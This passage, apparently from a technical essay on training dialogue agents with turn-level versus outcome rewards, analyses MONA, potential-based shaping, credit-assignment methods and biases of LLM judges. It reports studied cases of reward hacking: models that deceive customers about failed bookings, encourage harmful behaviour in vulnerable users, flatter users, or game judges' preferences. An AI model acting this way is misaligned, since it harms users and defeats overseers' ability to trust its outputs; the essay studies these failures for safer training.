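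The most worrying result for this position comes from *SOTOPIA-RL*, where GPT-4o's labels produced no gain when it made them without hindsight. Labels based only on the conversation so far are the kind of approval that MONA permits, and GPT-4o could not forecast the value of an utterance well enough for them to help. A better forecaster might, but using the outcome to supply the missing information would remove MONA's protection.

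A developer can compromise by crediting each reward to only a fixed number of earlier steps. In the grid environment, a longer window made the agent more capable but, past a certain length, also made it cheat. With noisier approval, the agent needed a longer window to do the task well. In a support chat, nobody knows in advance how many turns a harmful strategy needs, and the false warning earns its reward within two. Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for later systems whose strategies people might not understand. They did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, because they thought developers could still detect and fix those systems' hacks.

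### When the approver likes flattery

MONA does not prevent undesired replies that earn a high score immediately. Farquhar and colleagues say their method cannot solve sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear. Experiments with user approval show that such single-step hacks can be serious.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on positive and negative ratings from simulated users. In therapy-like conversations, the model learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who rewarded encouragement. It also learned to tell customers that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed. The model had been safety-trained and its behaviour was almost entirely acceptable at first, but harmful replies emerged within a few rounds of training.

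The team then made only 2% of the simulated therapy users susceptible and described them in their profiles as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while giving the others appropriate advice. It still did this when the profiles did not label susceptible users as gullible. A check of average conversations could easily miss this behaviour.

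Most of this harm did not require long-term planning. The therapy conversations contained only one reply from the model, so there was no later reward to exclude. A false booking confirmation earned approval immediately. Reward from later turns plausibly mattered in a third environment, where users asked whether to try something harmful. Those who did it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly, and the model learned to leave out the risks. Training on each reply's own score would remove that incentive, provided the score itself did not favour the bad advice. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to 10 steps and saw no significant increase in harm compared with horizons of one or two steps. They attributed this to unstable training, so the result is little evidence about whether longer horizons are safer.

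The team added GPT-4o-mini as another judge to remove conversations it classified as harmful from the training data, which helped in some cases. In the booking task, however, the model stopped lying about successful bookings but switched to the subtler hack of discouraging customers from booking at all, for example by bringing up the weather at their destination.

A commercial model showed a milder version of the same problem in April 2025. OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT on April 24 and 25 and began to withdraw it on April 28 because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's early assessment was that this and other changes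 had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before the release, the model had done well in standard evaluations and a small group of users had liked it, though some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI later said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat sycophancy as a reason to block a launch.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how users' interactions change over time. This counts against the idea that short-sighted training is the safer choice. Supporters of step approval can reply that users' ratings differ from an overseer's forecast of whether a reply will serve the user well, and that an overseer making that forecast might have rejected the flattery. But then the safety comes from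 the quality of the overseer's judgment, and short-sighted training adds no protection against flattery.

Crediting each reply with its own score may make a judge's bias easier for the policy to learn. Suppose a judge adds 0.1 to any reply that contains a compliment. With per-reply credit, the extra 0.1 goes only to the reply with the compliment. If each reply instead gets the total for a 15-turn conversation, variation in the other 14 scores partly hides the effect. More precise credit helps the policy learn good habits from fewer rollouts, and it should do the same for flattery.

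One proposed remedy for sycophancy is to show overseers a simulation of a reply's consequences before they rate it. If a reply told a customer that a failed booking had succeeded, the overseer would see the customer arrive at the airport without a ticket. Farquhar and colleagues oppose this because it puts outcomes back into the approval, as the frozen decision-maker did in their loan experiment. They would keep approval based on foresight and improve the overseer in other ways, such as giving human raters AI assistance.

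## Does turn-level reward improve the policy or change its goal?

Advocates of turn-level reward argue that a single score per conversation contains too little information, and Zhang calls credit assignment the core bottleneck of this kind of training. The lack of information is worst when every rollout fails. In *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models*, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on text versions of household chores and online shopping, with eight rollouts per task. In the first round, all eight rollouts failed on 9 of 16 household tasks and 14 of 16 shopping tasks. Such groups give GRPO no signal about the task, but a judge could still score opening the fridge higher than walking in circles.

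The policy may learn to collect turn rewards instead of reaching a good outcome. Whether a trainer can rule this out is partly a mathematical question, which was answered in 1999.

### Shaping without changing the goal

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. According to their description, quoted in Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), the agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point, because it earned reward while heading towards the goal and lost none while heading away.

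In an example from Klassen's slides, an agent loses 1 point for every move, earns 100 for reaching the goal, and gets a bonus of 3 for each forward move. A forward move followed by a backward move then earns 2 − 1 = 1 point, so an agent that goes back and forth for long enough collects more than one that reaches the goal. If each backward move loses another 3 points, the pair loses 2 points in total, the same as without the bonus.

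Suppose a judge in a support chat gives a point for every reply that calms the customer and nothing for a reply that upsets them. The policy could then earn the most points by repeatedly upsetting the customer and calming them down again.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the general form of the repair. The trainer chooses a function $\Phi$, called the potential, that gives every state a number, such as an estimate of how close the customer is to a solution. If $s_k$ is the state just before reply $k$, the extra reward for that reply is

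$$F_k = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k).$$

Adding $F_k$ to the existing reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged, provided the potential is 0 once the conversation has ended. To see why, add up the discounted extra rewards from turn $k$ to the last turn, $K$:

$$\sum_{j=k}^{K}\gamma^{\,j-k}F_j = \gamma^{\,K-k+1}\,\Phi(s_{K+1}) - \Phi(s_k) = -\Phi(s_k).$$

Every potential in between appears twice, with a plus sign for the turn that led to that state and a minus sign for the turn that left it, so these terms cancel. The return of turn $k$ changes from $G_k$ to $G_k - \Phi(s_k)$. The state $s_k$ is fixed before the policy chooses reply $k$, so the return for every possible reply shifts by the same amount and their ranking stays the same. In a policy gradient, $\Phi(s_k)$ is a baseline. Klassen adds that the same subtraction applies to any policy, so nearly optimal policies remain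 nearly optimal.

Suppose the potentials before the four turns of rollout A in the lamp conversation are 2, 3, 1 and 4, with 0 after the end. The extra rewards are then +1, −2, +3 and −4, which add up to −2, the negative of the starting potential. The false statement at turn 2 immediately loses 2 points. The final reply loses 4 points even though it books the delivery, because any reply that ended the conversation at that point would lose the same amount.

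Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the trainer knows more about the environment, any other change to the original reward, except rescaling it, may give the highest score to a policy that is worse under the original reward.

The condition that the potential must end at 0 is especially important in dialogue. A conversation never returns to the same history, so any series of turn scores can be written as changes in a running total, which can serve as the potential. Even a judge that gives a point for every compliment fits the formula. The policy's goal is protected because the potential drops to 0 on the last turn, which takes away all the points the policy has collected. A method that skips this step adds the final running total to the policy's goal.

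The theorem concerns which policy is best and doesn't guarantee faster learning, but Ng and colleagues found that good potentials can substantially reduce learning time. Wiewiora (2011) explained this effect for algorithms that store an estimated value for each action, by proving that shaping leads to the same updates as starting those estimates at the potential. According to Müller and Kudenko (2025), how much shaping helps depends on the initial estimates and the original rewards, and adding a constant to the potential can make it help more.

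GRPO stores no such estimates. If it gives every turn the rollout's total reward, correct shaping has no effect, because it subtracts the same $\Phi(s_1)$ from every rollout with the same opening, and subtracting the group's average cancels that change. Shaping can help when each turn gets its own return, since a potential that predicts how the conversation will end removes some of the noise. An ideal potential, according to Klassen, would equal the return that the best policy can expect from each state, but a trainer who already had that function would need little further training.

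### Rewards for getting closer

*MICA* rewards each reply with the fall in the user's distance from a target state, $r_k = \phi_{k-1} - \phi_k$. Without discounting, the return from turn $k$ also telescopes:

$$G_k = \sum_{j=k}^{K}(\phi_{j-1}-\phi_j) = \phi_{k-1}-\phi_K.$$

The distance before the reply, $\phi_{k-1}$, is a baseline that depends only on the state. The policy can influence the return only through the final distance $\phi_K$, so its goal is the same as with a single outcome reward of $-\phi_K$. In the example of the user who starts at distance 7, the comforting reply earned 2.31 and the analysis of their problem earned 0.22. If both conversations end at distance 2, both replies have a return of $7 - 2 = 5$.

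The final distance stays in the formula because it is the outcome *MICA* is designed to improve. If the outcome reward came from somewhere else, the final distance would be a side effect. For example, a trainer who checks the shop's database at the end and adds distance rewards along the way is training for two goals, a correct order and a satisfied customer.

The equivalence also depends on there being no discounting. Trainers of language models commonly set the discount factor to 1, as Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, but *MICA* sets it to 0.95. The distances in between then no longer cancel:

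$$G_k = \phi_{k-1} - (1-\gamma)\sum_{j=k}^{K-1}\gamma^{\,j-k}\phi_j - \gamma^{\,K-k}\phi_K.$$

For the first reply of a 15-turn conversation, the final distance has a weight of 0.49, and the distances after the first 14 turns share the other 0.51. The reward therefore favors making the user feel better early, even if the conversation ends slightly worse. Ng and colleagues' formula would avoid this because it discounts the potential after each turn, whereas *MICA* takes the difference without that discount.

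*MICA* then adds the immediate reward a second time, which changes the goal further. Suppose a user is at distance 5. Asking about a painful subject would raise the distance to 6 but lead to a final distance of 1, while a comforting remark would lower it to 4 and lead to a final distance of 2.

| Reply | Undiscounted return | Immediate reward | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painful question | 4 | −1 | 1.5 |
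| Comforting remark | 3 | +1 | 2.0 |

The question leads to the better outcome, but the average is higher for the comforting remark. *MICA*'s normalisation would change the numbers without removing the conflict. Even so, the equal mixture did better on EMPA than the return or the immediate reward alone. Training with few rollouts is noisy, and a clear signal for a slightly different goal can bring the policy closer to the intended goal than a noisy signal for the intended goal itself.

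### Turn credit that adds up to zero

In *EIBench*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to judge the overall conversation by the outcome reward alone and use turn rewards only to divide the credit among replies. In their environment, a language model plays a user in an emotionally difficult situation, such as a customer who demands a refund after the deadline. After each reply, the simulator updates two scores from 0 to 100, one for the user's negative emotion and one for their relationship with the assistant. The final state determines an outcome reward between −1 and 1, where 0 means the user ended as they began. The turn reward $r_k$ is the average improvement in the two scores, divided by 100. For example, a reply that lowers negative emotion by 6 and raises the relationship score by 6 earns 0.06.

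The simplest method would be to multiply the turn reward by a weight $\alpha$ and add it to the rollout's GRPO advantage $A$. Zhu, Huang and colleagues first subtract the rollout's average turn reward, $\bar r$:

$$A_k = A + \alpha\,(r_k - \bar r).$$

They call this Centered Turn-Credit GRPO, or CTC-GRPO. With their weight of 15, a three-turn conversation might look like this:

| | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Sum |
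|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turn reward | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Multiplied by 15 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 1.35 |
| After subtracting the average, 0.45 | +0.45 | −0.15 | −0.30 | 0 |

Without the subtraction, every turn in this conversation would get an offset of 0.45 added to its own credit. Rollout C of the lamp conversation had an outcome advantage of −0.39 because it ended worse than the group's average. An offset of 0.45 would raise its average advantage to +0.06, so training would reinforce it. This becomes more common as the policy improves, because most conversations then leave the user better off and receive a positive offset. The offset also depends on the conversation's length. A total improvement of 0.09 gives an offset of 0.45 per turn over three turns but 0.225 over six.

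The credits add up to zero over turns, but not necessarily over tokens. Each token receives the credit of its reply, so if the three replies have 40, 100 and 100 tokens, the sum over tokens is 18 − 15 − 30 = −27. With 100, 40 and 40 tokens, it is +27. The credits cancel only if the software averages over the tokens within each reply before it averages over replies. The untrained policy's average reply length grew from 78 characters at the first turn to 161 at the eighth, so the imbalance could be considerable early in training. By step 180, the average varied much less across turns, from about 103 to 122 characters.

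Subtracting the average doesn't fully preserve the goal either. Zhu, Huang and colleagues describe the method as redistributing credit without altering the outcome signal, which is true of the average advantage within one rollout. But the average turn reward includes rewards from later turns, which the current reply can influence. In a three-turn conversation, the turn credit for the first reply is

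$$\alpha\left(\tfrac{2}{3}r_1 - \tfrac{1}{3}(r_2+r_3)\right).$$

The first reply therefore loses turn credit for any improvement it makes possible later. Suppose a clarifying question leads to turn rewards of 0, 0.05 and 0.04, while immediate comfort leads to 0.03, 0.01 and 0.01. The question produces the larger total improvement but gets a turn credit of −0.45, compared with +0.20 for the comfort. The update favours the question only if its outcome advantage is more than 0.65 higher than the comfort's.

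A larger weight on the turn rewards makes this bias stronger, but with a very small weight they have almost no effect, because they typically differ from their average by only about 0.01. The team tried weights of 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20. Average scores increased until the weight reached 10 to 15, and fell at 20.

### What the turn rewards added

The team ran ablations on Qwen3-8B, with up to eight turns per conversation and eight rollouts per scenario. The scores below are outcome rewards multiplied by 100. The scenes test whether the model can comfort a user after a loss (support), hold a boundary under pressure (defence), regain trust after its own mistake (repair), and get to know someone new (charm).

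| Training | Support | Defence | Repair | Charm | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −43.3 | −21.4 | −35.9 | +14.6 | −22.4 |
| Outcome reward only | −6.2 | −16.0 | −14.1 | +22.6 | −4.9 |
| Turn rewards, average not subtracted | +23.6 | −2.0 | +7.8 | +14.2 | +10.0 |
| Full method | +43.5 | +0.2 | +15.6 | +37.8 | +22.4 |

Outcome training alone gained 17.5 points and stopped improving after about 80 of its 250 steps. Adding turn rewards with centring gained another 27.3 points, 12.4 of them from centring. Without centring, the policy did worse on charm than after outcome training alone. The comparison is a fair test of dense reward because the same simulator produces both the turn rewards and the final score, so the turn rewards add few new criteria for what counts as good. The team appears to have trained each version once, so the smaller differences may be noise.

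Part of the gain came from a simpler fix. The team set a floor of 0.1 on the standard deviation that GRPO divides by, so rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.49 give the first rollout an advantage of 0.1 instead of 1.41. Without this floor, the full method averaged only +14.4.

To check whether the policy had merely adapted to its simulator, Qwen3-Max, the team tested it with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the user:

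| Policy and simulated user | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, training simulator | −22.4 | +22.4 | 44.8 |
| 8B, unseen simulator | −23.7 | +16.6 | 40.3 |
| 32B, training simulator | +3.4 | +28.7 | 25.3 |
| 32B, unseen simulator | +5.8 | +18.9 | 13.1 |

The smaller model kept most of its gain with the unseen simulator, and the larger one kept about half. The 32-billion-parameter model beat all 15 models on the team's leaderboard with the training simulator, but seven of them scored higher than it did with the unseen one.

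Both models also gained about 12 points on SAGE, an outside benchmark. On EQ-Bench 3, another outside benchmark, judged by Claude Opus 4.6, their scores rose from 73.5 to 80.1 and from 74.3 to 84.5. Scores on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition fell by 2.1 and 3.7 points, while tests of science, code and instruction-following changed little. The team did not report outside benchmark results for an outcome-only policy, so these results show that the training transfers, but not how much the turn rewards contributed.

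### What outcome training improves in agents

An experiment on tools and games is less favourable to dense rewards. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters using GRPO and outcome rewards. They then compared the 4-billion-parameter model before and after training by sampling 16 actions from each version in the same situation.

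The quality of single actions could be measured in two environments. FrozenLake is a small grid game in which the agent crosses ice to reach a goal. A program can calculate the exact value of every move. In DeepCoder-MT, the agent submits a program, reads the test results and tries again, so the share of tests passed measures the quality of each submission. The trained model chose better actions in only 42.8% of FrozenLake situations and 46.8% of DeepCoder-MT situations. During training on DeepCoder-MT, the reward for whole tasks rose by 0.331 while the average quality of single actions fell by 0.097.

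The trained model was better at recovering from mistakes. After an inserted error, it chose the better next action in about two-thirds of cases. It finished 51.3% of these FrozenLake tasks, while the untrained model finished 38.6%.

The quality of single steps may have declined because the outcome reward didn't depend on it, rather than because of poor credit assignment. An agent that passes all the tests on its eighth submission gets the same reward as one that passes on its first. The false statement in the lamp conversation is similar, because the policy corrected it before the customer gave a rating.

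The team tested this by limiting the number of turns. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the 4-billion-parameter model solved at least once in eight attempts, with a quarter of the usual turns and with all of them. BFCL is a tool-calling benchmark. GiGPO and PPO both derive denser credit from the outcome. GiGPO does this by comparing actions that different rollouts took from the same state, and PPO does it with a model that predicts returns.

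| Training | FrozenLake, quarter | FrozenLake, all | BFCL, quarter | BFCL, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.3 | 61.6 | 3.0 | 26.4 |
| GRPO | 28.7 | 72.4 | 2.5 | 30.2 |
| GiGPO | 38.4 | 76.5 | 3.4 | 31.3 |
| PPO | 38.5 | 80.0 | 4.2 | 33.4 |
| GRPO with varied turn limits | 37.6 | 73.5 | 8.5 | 30.8 |

On FrozenLake, rewards based on the exact value of each move made success much less dependent on a generous turn limit, and GiGPO had a similar effect. On BFCL, where exact values cannot be calculated, GiGPO and PPO barely helped when the turn limit was tight. GPT-5.6-Sol, tested as a judge of single actions, could not consistently provide good step rewards, particularly on BFCL. GiGPO's result on FrozenLake also depends on the model. With all turns available, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with GiGPO solved 71.5% of tasks, compared with 78.0% for GRPO.

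Varying the turn limit during training improved BFCL performance more than the denser methods did. Each group of rollouts was given a random limit between 10% and 100% of the usual number of turns, and a rollout that ran out of turns received no reward. The policy could no longer rely on having turns left to fix mistakes, and the quality of its individual steps held steady or rose slightly. This method openly changes the goal by penalizing early mistakes more heavily, without using turn rewards. In customer service, a developer could similarly make the outcome reward depend on how long the customer had to wait.

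### When denser rewards help

Turn rewards are most useful when the policy almost never succeeds by chance. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to search Wikipedia once and then answer a question. Rules gave points for a working search and for results that contained the answer. The team compared three ways of using rewards with GRPO:

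| Training | Search score (maximum 0.5) | Exact answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 4.7% |
| Outcome only | 0 | 0% |
| Search and outcome rewards in one total | 0.37 | 33.5% |
| Separate credit for each turn | 0.39 | 50.1% |

With only the outcome reward, the policy no longer used the search tool successfully. Adding rewards for the search changed the training goal, and that alone raised the share of exact answers to 33.5%. Giving each turn its own credit then raised it to 50.1%, although the searches were hardly better. In this version, the search turn receives credit for both the search and the outcome, while the answer turn receives credit only for the outcome, which keeps a good search from reinforcing a wrong answer. This version also normalises the two kinds of reward independently, which changes their relative weight, so assigning credit by turn may not explain the whole improvement.

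This version of GRPO has to sample several actions from the same state at every turn, so the compute it needs grows exponentially with the number of turns. For longer tasks, Wei and colleagues used PPO with turn rewards, including scores from a language-model judge. This method trained more stably than PPO with sparse rewards and, on search tasks, answered the most questions correctly of the methods they compared.

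Fan and colleagues used a decision model, which answers yes-or-no questions with a probability, to estimate whether each step of a rollout had made progress. The model's input was the record of the rollout, including whether it had succeeded. The trainer standardised these scores and added them to the GRPO advantage. Success rose from 66.3% to 90.0% on the household tasks and from 59.1% to 72.2% on the shopping tasks. They state that their step credit is an auxiliary objective, not potential-based shaping, and that it can change what the policy converges to.

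This happened in the shopping tasks. An untrained agent usually buys the wrong product, so purchases scored below the average step and searches above it. When the trainer compared every step with that average, the agent learned to browse more and buy less. The team solved the problem by comparing purchases only with other purchases and searches only with other searches. The outcome reward alone then determined whether the agent should buy or keep looking.

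The source of the scores mattered just as much. In a control run on the household tasks, the team replaced the decision model with a rule that gave a point for any valid step that had an effect and did not repeat an earlier one. The agent learned to look around and examine objects without purpose. After 60 rounds it succeeded in 11.7% of validation tasks, compared with 32.0% for plain GRPO and 71.1% with the decision model. Each figure comes from one run.

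Dense rewards therefore have the best chance of helping when outcome-only training has stalled, the turn scores track progress towards the outcome, and the outcome reward is weighted heavily enough to outweigh them. *EIBench* was better placed to meet the second condition because its simulator produced both the turn scores and the outcome, while BFCL had no comparable source. The comparison in ITPO also fits this pattern. Using a weak judge to divide the outcome reward among turns barely improved on giving every turn the full reward, while a learned division did better.

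Turn-level rewards can discourage actions the task needs, a common failure that a trainer can check for before the first update. Fan and colleagues calculated the average score for each kind of action in the untrained agent's rollouts and checked whether the actions needed to finish the task scored above the overall average. In a support chat, a trainer could compare the average scores of clarifying questions, apologies, refusals and bookings. If clarifying questions scored below the average reply, comparing all replies with one another would train the policy to stop asking them, even when the best conversations began with one.

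## How accurately do judges score single turns?

A judge's errors can be random or biased. Random errors raise some scores and lower others, so they mostly average out over many rollouts. Bias favours the same kind of reply every time, so more rollouts don't remove it.

Suppose a judge scores support replies from 0 to 1. Its random error has a standard deviation of 0.2, and it adds 0.05 to longer replies. The difference between two scores has a standard deviation of $0.2\sqrt{2} \approx 0.28$, so the bonus for length is hard to notice in any one comparison. The table shows how likely the longer replies are to have the higher average score over many pairs.

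| Pairs averaged | Both kinds equally good | Longer kind worse by 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 53% |
| 100 | 96% | 76% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 99% |

In the last column, more data makes the trainer more confident in the wrong answer. Training runs easily produce enough data for this to happen. With eight rollouts of up to eight turns, as in *EIBench*, 250 training steps produce up to 16,000 scored replies, even with only one scenario per step.

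To measure a bias, researchers have to separate it from random error. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, sent each judge the same pair of answers twice, then again with an irrelevant change such as a fake citation. If the citation changes 12 of 100 verdicts and repetition alone changes 8, the bias is 4 points. They tested seven language-model judges and eight decision models, the kind of scorer that Fan and colleagues used for step credit. Every decision model was biased in at least three of twelve tests. Emotional tone had the largest effect. When the better answer was rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. The language-model judges from 2026 were less biased.

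### Judging before and after the ending

A reply's effect often appears only later. In the lamp conversation, a question about timing helps the policy book a Friday delivery later on. A judge that sees only the history has to predict such effects. The best score it could give is the expected outcome, $\mathbb{E}[R(\tau) \mid h^k, y^k]$, which will still differ from the actual outcome in many conversations because the judge can't see the customer's goal or the policy's later replies. Those errors are random, but a judge that regularly mistakes clarifying questions for stalling is biased against them.

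A judge that reads the finished dialogue has less to predict, but it may credit a turn just because the dialogue ended well. This does little harm if a useless remark is equally common in good and bad conversations. However, a remark like "Glad we sorted that out!" appears almost only after a success, so a judge influenced by the ending will consistently overrate it. Human labels may not expose this error, because people who read the whole conversation, as the experts in the ITPO study did, also know the ending.

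In *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), judges that saw only the conversation so far and the new reply predicted users' ratings poorly. The data contained 6,474 replies that 90 users had rated from 1 to 5 in conversations about recipes, gifts, travel and learning a skill. Scores from five versions of a judge built on Qwen3-8B had correlations of only 0.13 to 0.21 with the users' ratings, so even the best version accounted for about 4% of the variation. Copying the same user's rating of a similar earlier reply gave a higher correlation, 0.33. A judge given a summary of the user's past ratings reached 0.36, and GPT-5.4-mini reached 0.42 with the same kind of summary on a smaller set of users.

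Much of what the generic judges missed was therefore about the user. Larger judges may do better than this result suggests, and the users were mostly Chinese students. A user's satisfaction with a reply also differs from the reply's effect on the outcome, though satisfaction should be easier to predict.

Some systems show the judge even less. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored each chatbot reply after seeing only that reply and the user message before it. The average of these scores closely tracked the score for the full conversation, but the method cannot detect when messages further back change what a reply means. For example, the judge would miss the danger in "That sounds like a good plan" if the user had described a plan for self-harm five messages earlier. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested audio models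 as safety judges for spoken dialogues and found that how reliably a judge caught a problem also depended substantially on which turn contained it.

### Features that sway judges

Judges tend to prefer longer replies, but so do people, and only the difference counts as bias. In the multi-turn spoken dialogues of *MTalk-Bench* (2025), the preference for length was 17.3% for language-model judges and 12.9% for people. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, when human annotators rated two replies as equally good but a judge chose a winner, the judge chose the longer reply 68.7% of the time.

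The effect of length looks larger in medical consultations. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models each play the doctor in 200 simulated consultations, then had the same models rank the results without knowing which model had produced each one. Doubling the length of a doctor's replies was associated with a rank 1.7 to 3.0 places better out of eight. Longer replies may have contained better medical advice, so some of that improvement could be deserved. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, avoided this problem by adding the same harmless filler text to answers. Their measure of length bias was 0.55 for a judge with 1.7 billion parameters and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models.

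Flattery produces a wider gap between judges and people. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), language-model judges preferred the sycophantic version of a reply about 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time. Trained reward models have a related weakness. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on questions where the user suggested an answer. When a model had originally been right, it switched to the user's suggestion between 12% and 87% of the time, depending on the model and the question set. Both tests used single replies, so they don't show whether flattery has a stronger effect when spread over a long conversation.

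A confident tone also raises scores. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), language models rated job interview answers, giving confident answers an average of 3.28 and hedged ones 2.61. In *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026), researchers made one of two candidate answers more assertive, and the judges' verdicts shifted by 4 to 11 percentage points. The shift was larger, 8 to 14 points, when the judge reasoned through a structured set of criteria. In the lamp conversation, a judge with this bias might prefer the false claim that the shop never replaces damaged goods to an honest "I'm not sure, let me check."

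The order in which a judge sees two replies used to be a major concern, but the latest evidence is mixed. Lukassen and colleagues found that swapping the replies hardly affected the 2026 language-model judges, and five judges in *Judging the Judges* (2026) had an order bias of at most 0.04. But MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7% of its verdicts after a swap in Yang and colleagues' test, though some of those changes may have been random. When the judges in *PRIMEAPE* compared overall quality, they chose the first reply in both orders in 16.4% of comparisons and the second in both orders in 5.4%. A trainer can cancel most of this bias by asking for a verdict in each order, and the bias doesn't arise if the judge scores one reply at a time.

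Formatting is harder to correct for. Four of the five judges in *Judging the Judges* strongly preferred text with headings and bullet points to plain prose with the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, these judges chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, and two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average.

The best multi-turn evidence is for self-preference. For each consultation, Ansari and colleagues subtracted the rank given by the judge that had played the doctor from the average rank given by the seven other judges. On average, judges ranked their own consultations 0.53 to 0.62 places higher than the others did, and this gap did not clearly change between two and eight messages. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own eight-message consultations 1.20 places higher. In a separate test with single answers to doctors' questions, the average gap was 1.22 places. Showing the judges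 which model had written each answer slightly reduced that gap, so they were probably responding to style or content rather than to the model's name.

Part of the effect may arise because the judge can't solve the problem either. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that such a judge may prefer a wrong answer whoever wrote it. The paper therefore compares how often a judge favours its own wrong answer with how often it favours one from another model of similar ability. The medical study has no such baseline, and its physician review was unfinished, so the study can't show whether the judge or the panel was closer to the truth.

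Self-preference may do less harm in training than in comparisons between models. All the rollouts in a GRPO group come from the same policy, and subtracting the group's average reward removes any bonus that every reply receives equally, though a bonus for replies that sound more like the judge would remain.

### Finding a planted flaw

Testing a judge on single turns requires knowing which turns are bad, so Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted the flaws themselves in *RankJudge*. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of conversations about the same document, which could be a machine learning paper, a medical abstract or a company's annual report. The user created the same difficulty in both conversations, but one assistant handled it well while the other made a single mistake in a single turn. For example, both users might ask something that the document doesn't answer, and one assistant would admit that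 it didn't know while the other invented an answer. The judge therefore couldn't find the flaw just by looking for a difficult question.

GPT-5.5 then checked that the plan made sense, that the flaw appeared only in the intended turn, and that the document supported every other factual claim. Of 1,200 pairs, 821 passed. The team removed pairs on which all judges had the same result, pairs that a human audit found faulty, and the hardest 5%, which left 652.

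A judge got credit only if it picked the better conversation, the flawed turn and the type of flaw. The team rated judges and conversation pairs on a common Elo scale, like chess players. A judge with rating $R_j$ gets a pair with rating $R_q$ right with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_q - R_j)/400}}.$$

The 21 judges ranged from 762 to 1,959. The hardest flaw was answering an ambiguous question without asking for clarification, with a median rating of 1,525. Invented answers and needless refusals were the easiest, at 849. For pairs of median difficulty, these ratings imply the following success rates:

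| Judge | Rating | Invented answer | Failure to ask for clarification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,959 | over 99% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,510 | 98% | 48% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 1,373 | 95% | 29% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 762 | 38% | 1% |

This is a problem for turn-level rewards, because clarifying questions are a major reason to train on whole conversations. Some of the difficulty may come from the labels, however. The team removed 17 pairs because of the human audit, and 11 of them involved this flaw, so people may also disagree about when a question is ambiguous enough to need clarification. Weaker judges also lost credit by calling too many different flaws "evasion", although dropping the flaw type from the test barely changed the judges' ranking.

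In training, a judge often has to score a conversation or reply on its own. The team had each judge separately rate the conversations in a sample of 100 pairs on a scale of 1 to 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the good conversation more than 4 points higher on average, but the gap was less than 1 point for the three weakest judges. Rewriting the instructions doesn't seem to fix a weak judge. Claude Opus 4.7 was less accurate with each of four revised prompts than the older Opus 4.6 was with the original prompt.

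Self-preference also affected this test. Opus 4.7 rose from 11th to 3rd among the judges when it wrote the conversations instead of GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.5 fell from 2nd to 7th. The other 19 judges kept almost the same order. The best models released since May 2026 may do better, but many dialogue experiments used weaker judges. Qwen2.5-14B, which divided the credit in the ITPO comparison, is older than all 21 models tested. The benchmark tests only whether a judge can recognise a bad reply, which is easier than estimating how much the reply changed the outcome.

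### Combining several judges

If judges make different mistakes, a combination should be more accurate than any one of them. In *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple Judges*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compare about 11,000 pairs of multi-turn dialogues. They then trained a small scoring layer on top of an 8-billion-parameter reward model to predict the judges' preferences. The training procedure estimates how reliable each judge is, so the five votes don't count equally.

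Suppose one judge is right 90% of the time and prefers dialogue B, while two others are each right 60% of the time and prefer A. If B is better, the probability of these votes is $0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.144$. If A is better, it is $0.1 \times 0.6 \times 0.6 = 0.036$. With no other information, there is an 80% chance that B is better, even though A won the vote.

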